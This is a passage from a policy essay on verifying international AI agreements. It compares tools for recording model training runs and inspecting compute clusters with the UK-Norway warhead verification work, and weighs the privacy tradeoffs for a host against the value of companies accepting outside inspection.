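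The main argument against starting now is that researchers do not know what they will have to verify. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, and Lucid describes its list as its best guess. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded in 2015 that generic tools may not suit a particular treaty, and the same may be true for AI. Cankaya tries to avoid the problem by recording enough detail to identify each run of a model, so that inspectors could later test almost any rule. He believes that cruder measures, such as the total amount of training, would not catch a host cheating on more detailed rules.

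This flexibility requires the host to trust an instrument more, because the instrument records more. For that reason, some warhead researchers turned to circuits that never collect a complete spectrum. A treaty that only capped the number of chips would not need such detailed records, and a host might reasonably refuse to create them. Researchers can reduce the risk of building a system that doesn't suit the eventual agreement by developing a simple system alongside the ambitious one and trying both on several mock agreements, as the Institute for Progress proposes.

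Plant's worry that verification research can substitute for commitments also applies to AI. The US government can discuss testing with China while the US president resists new guardrails, and a company can praise verification while refusing to host a network tap. So far there is no good evidence that anyone is using the research this way, partly because governments have spent so little on it.

AI companies could provide evidence of their intentions sooner than Britain could. They own the equipment, need no treaty and would break no non-proliferation law by letting a rival's inspectors in. A company that agreed to a test on a working cluster chosen by someone else, with the failures published, would be making a real sacrifice, and Britain never took a comparable step with Norway.
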